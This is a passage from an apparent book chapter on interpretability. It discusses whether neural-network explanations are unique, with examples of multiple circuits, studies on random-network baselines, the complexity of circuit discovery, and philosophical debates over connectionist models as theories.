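In a network that had learned the two-switch task, the researchers started with circuits and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. When they started with algorithms instead, they found 159 minimal ways to match an algorithm to the network's activations with a perfect score. These matches involved more than one algorithm, and the same algorithm could match the network in several places.

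A circuit can have several interpretations. In the two-switch network described at the beginning, hidden unit A is positive when at least one switch is on, and B is positive when both are, so the output means "at least one, but not both". But an analyst could let a zero in A mean "yes", so that A's condition becomes "neither switch is on". The output then means "neither A's condition nor B's is true". These two descriptions differ only in their labels, so counting them separately overstates the disagreement. "The first is on and the second is off, or the reverse" is a more serious alternative because it has different intermediate steps.

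The problem occurs in language models as well as toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested models from three families on ordinary questions. It tried every subset of the groups of hidden units that an analyst would report as responsible for an answer. Alternative groups that were also sufficient for the answer were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. That is encouraging for confident answers, but the search covered only subsets of groups already found, so there could be alternatives elsewhere in the model.

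### Two paths to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of a network with several circuits for one task. The network's input is 0 or 1, and two hidden units, A and B, copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1.

The four candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, both units, and neither unit. To test a circuit, the analyst sets everything outside it to zero and checks whether the network still gives the right outputs. Every circuit passes except the empty one. If the analyst prefers the smallest circuit that passes, A alone and B alone remain, and nothing about the network favors either because the two units do exactly the same thing.

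An intervention shows which explanation is right, as the receipt with two coffees did. With an input of 0, the analyst sets A to 1, and the output becomes 1. If B alone computed the output, it would be 0. The same test on B rules out A alone, which leaves only the circuit with both units.

If at least one explanation fits perfectly, adding tests can only reduce the number that do. The tests to add are obvious in this network, but in a large one, a second path may take over only for certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

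### The dead salmon and random networks

The "dead salmons" of the title come from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had not corrected for the number of places they checked. If each place has a 5% chance of a false alarm, checking 1,000 places will produce about 50.

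The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with an untrained copy of BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the untrained network's activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A standard correction would remove these correlations, but it would not help with harder cases, such as the autoencoders that scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones.

*Dead Salmons* separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

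- *Estimation error*: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the analyst ran many tests without correcting for their number.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch*: the analyst measures one thing and claims another, for example by treating a successful probe as proof that the network uses what the probe found.

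More data helps with estimation error but not with the other three problems, and the paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of them. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the network the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. They should then report the result's uncertainty, compare the result with explicit alternatives, and report all explanations that tie.

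The simplest alternative is that the network computes nothing relevant. To test this, researchers apply the same method to randomized copies and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

With 20 copies, none of which matches the real network, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper tried this on probes, with 100 randomized copies in each test. Probes for whether a review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information. A word's identity is a good predictor of its part of speech, and random layers preserve that identity.

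A third test used place names and a Pythia model. The model's representations of the names, before any layer processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. By the last layers, the trained model accounted for clearly more of the variation than the random layers did.

These comparisons take little effort and are worth making, but beating a random network is a low bar, by the paper's own account. In the two-path network, "A alone" and "B alone" would both clear it. Researchers who state their questions and permitted explanations can still choose ones that favor their own account, though readers can at least see what they chose.

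### A processor with a known explanation

Testing a method on a random network shows whether it reports structure that isn't there. The opposite test uses a system for which researchers know exactly what a good method should find. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Others had already mapped its 3,510 transistors and built an exact simulation, so Jonas and Kording could record or alter anything in it.

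Engineers explain such a chip at several levels. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two stored numbers) and goes on to the next. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulated chip: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still produced its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference, and disabling any one of the remaining 186 stopped only one game. These 186 perform small general operations that only one of the games happened to use while starting up, but a naive analyst might mistake some of them for "Donkey Kong transistors".

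Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though their functions weren't directly related to it. Another method reduced all the activity to a few patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory. These findings were correct but revealed almost nothing about how the chip processes instructions.

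This is mostly the fourth failure, mismatch. *Donkey Kong* needed certain transistors, but running *Donkey Kong* was not their function. The test is somewhat harsh, because the researchers only simulated the games starting up and could not isolate a single operation. They say that running chosen code would have made the damage more informative, and that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one, which would be "what-then-where". Modern swapping tests might well confirm an adder once somebody had thought of it, but the engineers' account did not come from the data alone.

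### Changing the analyst's settings

Two analysts may also look at the same network with the same software and reach different conclusions because they chose different settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this happens for GPT-2's smallest model on sentences like the one in which Bob gives the bill to Ann. Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published software:

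- the formula for ranking connections by importance;
- the way of removing a connection;
- the altered sentences that supply replacement activations;
- the measure of how good a circuit is;
- the cutoff that determines how large the circuit has to be;
- the wording of the prompts;
- the random seed, which selects the test sentences.

This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cutoff. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most to the behavior and how many components were involved. The most common statement, at 41%, was that the behavior came from early layers and many components. The next, at 28%, was that it came from late layers and few components.

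| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs of analyses that disagreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The measure of how good a circuit is | 59.4% |
| The circuit's size, with statements that mention only layers | 27.1% |

The last figure is the fairest, because larger circuits involve more components. Random circuits of equal size disagreed more often, so the method does better than chance. Mahale wanted to know whether companies could use such statements to document their systems under the EU's AI Act, and proposed that at least 80% of defensible analyses should agree, but actual agreement was well below that.

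Some of the disagreement comes from circuits that few analysts would defend. A third of the circuits contained only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits of that size chose the right name about half the time, which is no better than guessing. But among circuits with 2,000 connections, 57% of pairs still disagreed. With 5,000 or more, all the statements agreed, but so did the statements for random circuits of that size. The study covers one model and one task.

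### Which searches are computationally hard

An obvious way to reduce the disagreement would be to find the best circuit instead of whichever one the settings lead to. Checking every subset of hidden units would mean checking 2³⁰ subsets, about a billion, for a network with 30 units, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for one with 300. The question is whether a cleverer search can avoid most of this work.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proved that many circuit discovery questions are intractable for ordinary layered networks, which also form part of every standard transformer. A search that answered one of these questions quickly for every network would also give a fast way to solve a large family of famous problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution, so such a search probably doesn't exist.

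| Question about a network | Result |
|---|---|
| Does a circuit of at most a given size reproduce the output for one input? | Intractable |
| Does one reproduce the output for every input? | Intractable, and probably harder |
| How many such circuits are there? | Intractable |
| Would removing some small set of units change the output? | Intractable |
| Would patching some small set of units produce another input's output? | Intractable |
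| Which units are active for one set of inputs and not for another? | Tractable |
| Which circuit works for one input, and which of its units can it not do without? | Tractable |

The difficulty remains in shallower networks. It also remains when the goal is only a circuit close to the smallest size, because several kinds of guaranteed approximation have also been ruled out. The counting result matters most for identifiability, since someone who has found one circuit has no generally fast way to count how many others would have done as well.

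The circuit in the last row is called *quasi-minimal*. It may contain useless units, but the analyst knows at least one unit that it needs. One can find such a circuit by removing units one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last unit removed, which is necessary to the circuit. The circuit found depends on the order of removal. In the two-path network, removing A first leads to "B alone", and removing B first leads to "A alone". Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method also removes components one by one. They think this explains why it often finds something useful and why its results vary so much.

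These worst-case results mean that no fast method works on every network, though one may work on a particular trained network. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that several of the questions about a single input can be converted into a standard logic puzzle, choosing yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of conditions. This puzzle is also intractable in the worst case, but existing programs solve many large examples of it. Trained networks may also have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far points the other way. They conclude that the results should not "paralyze efforts" and suggest asking for circuits that are easier to find and still useful.

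### Doing without a single explanation

An explanation may not need to be unique, as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this view, and *Dead Salmons* largely accepts it, holding that the right explanation depends on what someone wants to know. Once that person has fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, which explanation is best is a matter of fact.

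An explanation is reliable only for the kinds of question on which someone has tested it. The explanation "A alone" predicts every output of the two-path network. But if an engineer removed A to stop the network from ever outputting 1, its outputs would stay the same, because B would still copy the input. Good predictions are also not enough to show how the network produces its outputs, because a rival explanation that predicts equally well may describe a different method.

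Others would rather tighten the criteria until one explanation is left. In the café, assuming that a coffee and a muffin cost the same would make the prices identifiable, at $3.50 each, but both prices would be wrong. A preference for small circuits is a similar assumption. It might be a good one, but it gives no reason to pick A over B. According to *Dead Salmons*, Méloux and colleagues still had many incompatible circuits after requiring circuits to be accurate and minimal.

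Adding interventions is safer because it relies on evidence instead of preference, but it requires more experiments and some idea of which ones will distinguish the candidates. Another option is to require stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which rephrasing the prompts changed the circuits markedly, and aims to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same when the examples change. Such a guarantee would make results easier to reproduce, but a method that always removed A first would be stable and still miss A every time.

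The most attractive reply is that the competing explanations agree at a higher level. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) varied the inputs but kept the task the same in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights. The search returned circuits with different connections that did the same job and could replace one another. On this view, the variety is mostly an artifact of the search, and the circuits belong to one equivalence class, much as Clark suggested for networks with different weights.

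Mahale tested this explanation on the GPT-2 circuits and rejected it. Interchangeable circuits should get the same sentences right, but agreement beyond chance was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. Agreement stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, so poor circuits are not the whole reason. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of sentences even if their mistakes are unrelated, so high raw agreement between good circuits is weak evidence that they work alike. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs, while Mahale varied many other settings, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Analyses may well find the same mechanism when they differ only in their examples, but may not when they also differ in how they remove connections and score circuits.

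Explanations that agree at a higher level also leave out detail. The abstract account of modular addition covers both the clock and the pizza but can't be used to predict which sums a pizza network gets wrong. Sun and Toneva accept that one network can have several correct interpretations at different levels of detail. They prove that if analysts may pick whatever level makes two networks match, any two networks with the same outputs will count as working the same way. In the two-path network, "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all imply that the network outputs its input, which anyone could have known from the task description before training it.

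## Whether a described network counts as an explanation

If everyone agreed on how a network pronounces written English, their account would explain the network, but it might not explain how people read aloud. The network could be only weakly equivalent to a human reader, meaning that it gives the same pronunciations by a different method. Most connectionists of the 1980s and 1990s wanted to explain the mind, while most interpretability researchers want to explain the network itself.

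### Whether a trained network is a theory of the mind

McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that connectionist networks are neither theories of human cognition nor simulations of theories, though they may help people develop theories. A weather program, by contrast, simulates a theory of the weather, because its programmers put in equations that meteorologists already had. The builders of a reading network may have no theory of reading to put in. If the network then reads well, they still have no theory, because a list of its weights doesn't show which of its features matter.

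The psychologist Christopher Green made a sharper version of this argument in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998). He argues that every part of a good theory has a specific role. Nobody could see Mendel's genes, but each accounted for a particular trait. One computer model of grammar has a rule for attaching nouns to noun phrases, and without it the model's sentences would be ungrammatical. But Green expects that there is no particular reason why a network has a "unit 123", and that the network would probably do as well without it. Nobody would conclude from a successful model with 326 units that the mind contains 326 of anything, since 325 or 350 might have worked too.

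Green imagines a historian who trains a network to predict the outcomes of political uprisings from factors such as the state of the economy and public morale. The network has 72 hidden units and predicts accurately, but the historian cannot tell what any of them stands for, and so has learned very little about revolutions. Green thinks connectionists could avoid this problem by treating units as literal neurons. They would then have to give up units that excite some of their neighbors and inhibit others, because few neurons in mammals' brains do both. Most networks have such units.

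This objection applies to networks that nobody has interpreted. Green accepts that a simulation adds to our knowledge once someone can interpret its internal activity, but doubts that anyone can. *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (Green, 2001) describes a network that learned 80% of a set of standard logical transformations and then got the other 20% right. Green holds that its hidden units cannot be described in logical terms. That may be true of this network, but Berkeley and colleagues had already found hidden units that could be interpreted in a different logic network, so it isn't true in general.

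Even if the network were readable, the historian would still have to test any idea drawn from it. If one of the 72 units responded when bread was expensive and soldiers were unpaid, the historian would have a hypothesis about revolutions to check in the archives.

Mark Seidenberg, who built the 1989 reading network with McClelland, defended connectionist theories in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993). He distinguished *descriptive* theories, which summarize experimental results and predict new ones, from *explanatory* theories, which rely on a few general principles that have support from outside the task. Connectionism can supply such principles, and a simulation tests what follows from them in a particular case. For reading, Seidenberg claimed, among other things, that the mind has no separate entry for each word and that one mechanism pronounces regular words, exceptions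 and made-up words.

A simulation is not a decisive test of a general principle. The 1989 network had trouble with made-up words, which looked like evidence against a single mechanism. Plaut and McClelland's network, with a new encoding and other changes, then handled them nearly as well as people do, so the original failure didn't refute the general principle. A success doesn't confirm the principle either, because it may be due to the encoding.

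Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied to Green that scientists put forward theories and use models to help them do so. On this view, the theory is in the article a researcher writes about the network, and its terms need not refer to single units.

Goldsmith's best example concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people may misread "cat" as "cot", which looks similar, or as "dog", which has a related meaning. An earlier network had produced both kinds of error when its builders damaged it. In 1993 David Plaut and Tim Shallice varied the number of units, the connections, the training procedure and the way of testing the damaged network, and the mixture of errors largely remained. All the versions had *attractors*, patterns of activity that a network settles into from any sufficiently similar pattern. Each familiar meaning had its own attractor. Damage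 can shift the boundaries between attractors, so that the network settles into the wrong meaning for a word.

Plaut and Shallice answer the question about 326 units well. They changed the number of units, found that it hardly mattered, and made a claim about attractors instead. Green had expected modelers to retreat from details to general features, and complained that this would leave too little to refute. But someone could refute the claim about attractors by building a network without attractors that makes the same mixture of errors.

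### What a trained network could reveal about people

Stich distinguishes two ways of interpreting a network as a model of a person. On the *modest* interpretation, the trained network does the task roughly as people do, and training is just a convenient way to program it. On the *developmentally realistic* interpretation, the training also resembles the way people learn. For a network that forms past tenses, the modest interpretation requires its finished performance to resemble an adult's, and the realistic one also requires its mistakes during training to resemble a child's.

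Clark and Elman needed the second interpretation when they compared "starting small" with childhood. Besides the implausibility of backpropagation, Stich objects that programs that manipulate symbols had also been learning to recognize patterns, since at least 1966. In comparisons that Stich cites, these programs were about as accurate as networks, learned much faster and also coped well with damage. This is a problem for the modest interpretation too, because if both kinds of system can do the task, a network's success is no evidence that people work like networks rather than like symbol-manipulating programs. Networks have since become far better at recognizing images, but outperforming other programs doesn't make them more like people.

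Berkeley concedes that backpropagation is biologically implausible, and that we can draw conclusions about people directly from a model only if both use the same procedure. Berkeley still defends trained networks as a source of hypotheses. Hidden units detect properties of the input that help to solve the task. If every network that learns the task detects the same property, researchers can guess that people detect it too, and then test that guess in an experiment on people.

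Berkeley also gives a reason to expect trained networks to provide good guesses about how the mind works. Evolution tends to produce makeshift solutions, such as the giant panda's "thumb", which is an extended wrist bone, and the mind may be makeshift in the same way. Scientists are bad at inventing clumsy solutions because programming and logic classes teach them to prefer elegant ones, but training a network doesn't favor elegance.

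A network can solve a problem clumsily in many ways. Its architecture, encoding and starting weights all influence its solution, although Berkeley says that the only restriction on which properties the hidden units detect is that they must solve the problem. There is no reason to expect these influences to push a network towards the brain's particular shortcuts. Networks may also differ from each other, as the question-forming models did. Berkeley's proposal still works despite these objections, because the experiment on people shows whether the guess was right. But the proposal does depend on being able to interpret the hidden units, which Berkeley acknowledges was controversial.

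### Useful, real or approximately right

Researchers who want to explain only the network have to justify describing it in terms of rules or clusters, because its calculation involves only activations and weights. They don't have to show that the network resembles a person.

Clark justified such descriptions by saying that they group systems in an interesting and useful way. To explain how a description can be useful without naming a cause, Clark borrowed an argument from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. A sealed glass vessel breaks because the gas inside it gets hotter. Strictly speaking, particular molecules break the glass, but if they hadn't, others would have. The rise in temperature explains the break because it guaranteed that *some* molecules would break the glass. Clark thought that clusters explain a network's success in the same way, by capturing what successful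 networks have in common, even though the individual weights cause the success.

Sutton, in the volume edited by Slezak and colleagues, objects that a useful explanation can refer to things that don't exist. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. Sutton therefore requires a legitimate explanation to refer to real things that have effects and that are also *reducible* to a lower level. In Sutton's weak sense of the word, things are reducible if they are either identical to lower-level things or depend on them, as being a watch depends on some arrangement of parts, which may be quite different from one watch to the next.

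Reduction of this kind doesn't eliminate the higher level. Finding out what a watch is made of shows that there is a watch. Sutton also argues that Clark's way of separating causes from useful descriptions goes too far. If only the lowest level causes anything, then weights don't cause anything either, because they depend on physical particles. Sutton suspects that clusters are causes, since they exist in the activations that the weights produce.

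Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) presents a third view, that a network satisfies many "soft" constraints as well as it can rather than following strict rules. It can break any one constraint to satisfy others. Its behavior may still match a strict rule under ideal conditions. According to Sutton, such rules tend to fail when a problem has no proper solution or when the network has too little time. The network still gives a sensible answer in these cases, but the rule doesn't predict it.

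The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a small language model shows how the three views differ. The model averages a bracket signal, so it closes long nested lists wrongly. An analyst might mistakenly say that it counts opening brackets.

The counting description looks legitimate by Clark's standard, because it is useful for most lists and groups the model with others that close lists correctly. Clark could reply that the averaging description is more useful because it also predicts the errors. But someone who never works with long nested lists would gain nothing from the averaging description, and the counting description would still be false.

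Sutton can reject the counting description because nothing in the circuit is a count. That seems right, but reducibility has little to do with it, because anything an analyst calculates from the activations depends on them. This includes the clusters in Bullinaria's reading network, even though the network did not use the distances that defined them. The condition that matters is Sutton's other one, that the things described have effects, and researchers can test it by intervening.

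Smolensky would treat counting as a good approximation that breaks down under some conditions, which fits this case well. But an analyst who knows only the approximation can't tell where it will fail. Gao and colleagues predicted the failure by looking at the lower level.

### Explaining the training instead of the weights

Looking for a description of the trained network may be a mistake. In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They concluded that such networks are much easier to understand through the code that creates them than through their trained weights, and suggested that the same might be true of brains. On this view, the thin specification, together with the architecture, data and learning rule, is already the explanation.

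Some facts about trained networks do need to be explained by how the networks were trained. The weights of a modular-addition network show that it uses waves, but explaining why requires analyzing its training. GPT-4's trouble with improbable sentences is also easier to understand given its training objective. But the same code can produce networks that work differently. The models that learned to move different verbs had the same architecture, data and objective, so these can't explain why a particular model moves the first verb. Adding the random seed would determine the model exactly, but someone would still have to run the code and examine the result to learn which rule the model follows.

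In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious form of this approach, called *learning mechanics*. They begin with the same four ingredients (architecture, data, task and learning rule), all of which are explicit, and researchers can record every weight and activation during training. A theory is difficult because the ingredients interact in complicated ways. Simon and colleagues therefore want to predict averages and other broad quantities, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

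One of their examples concerns the step size in gradient descent. Under the standard setup, the best step size gets smaller as networks get wider, so builders would have to search for it again at every size. Theorists studied what happens as the width approaches infinity and wrote the step size as

η₀ × widthᶜ

Theory fixes the exponent *c*, and experiments on a small network fix η₀. With the right exponents for this and related settings, the best η₀ hardly changes with width, so builders can reuse it in a network that would be too expensive to experiment on. Making this useful prediction requires no knowledge of what the network has learned. The theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at realistic widths, which are far from infinite.

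Other parts of the program are still unrealized. For example, nobody can yet reliably calculate from first principles how fast a model's loss will fall as the model grows. The case for a general theory would be stronger if differently trained networks ended up alike, and some do. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. Whether networks also learn similar representations depends on how researchers measure similarity.

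Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They accept that the theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they don't expect it to replace the study of trained networks. They hope it will show when common assumptions hold, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. They also hope it will explain how the mechanisms in networks came to exist, as evolution did for biology. This role is more plausible than one kind of explanation replacing the other.

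### Mechanisms and explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are stricter about what counts as a mechanistic explanation. They set four requirements:

- It concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as a program that calls the network repeatedly.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
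- It traces a chain of causes from input to output without gaps.
- Evidence could show it to be false.

They illustrate the third requirement with a metal rod that expands when heated. One can explain the expansion by the law that metals expand when heated, or by the rod's atoms vibrating more and moving further apart. Only the second explanation describes a mechanism. A law of learning mechanics that relates a network's size to its loss would resemble the first.

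Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviorally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. The counting description of the bracket circuit is not explanatorily faithful, even on lists where it is behaviorally faithful. Explanatory faithfulness serves much of the purpose Sutton intended for reducibility and is easier to check.

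Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation of this kind, given in terms of its own internal structure. That is hard to reconcile with the many circuits and algorithms that Méloux and colleagues found in one small network, unless the ideal explanation contains far more detail than anyone would report. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that the best explanation for a given person depends on the concepts that person already has and on what the explanation is for. They also acknowledge that the enterprise assumes people can understand most of what matters in a network. They call this assumption "explanatory optimism" and leave the arguments for it to future work.

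Iwan Williams and colleagues argued in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability needs philosophers as continuing partners to help clarify its concepts and examine its assumptions. Stich's question about what in a network represents anything shows how this can work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and changing the activations can make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. Researchers can now test these conditions, though philosophers may still dispute them. Othello-GPT's activations seem to meet all three for the state of the board, judging by the probing and editing experiments.

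Two explanations can both meet the requirements for a mechanistic explanation and still conflict, as the matrix and coset accounts of shuffling appeared to. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose choosing between them by their *explanatory virtues*, features that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, and unification (connecting observations that had seemed separate).

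Another virtue is being *hard to vary*. It guards against explanations that survive only because someone keeps adding exceptions. They define a score,

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would raise its score. Suppose an explanation takes 20 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰. Using logarithms to base 2, its score is −10 − 20 = −30. An exception that costs 5 more bits and raises the probability to 1 in 2⁸ gives −8 − 25 = −33, so it isn't worth adding. If it raised the probability to 1 in 2², the score would be −27, and the original explanation would need revising.

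Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate clustering poorly because it identifies no causal mechanism. They rate circuits higher on this but low on unification, since researchers usually study one circuit at a time and seldom ask how it relates to others. They prefer the compact proofs that Gross and colleagues introduced, which reward both accuracy and simplicity. (Jaburi helped to write the proofs for the shuffling networks.) Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want interpretability researchers to look for general laws, and suggest that the science of deep learning may supply some.

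Explanatory virtues such as simplicity cannot replace experiments. In the two-path network, "A alone" is a simpler explanation than the true one, and only an intervention shows that B also contributes.
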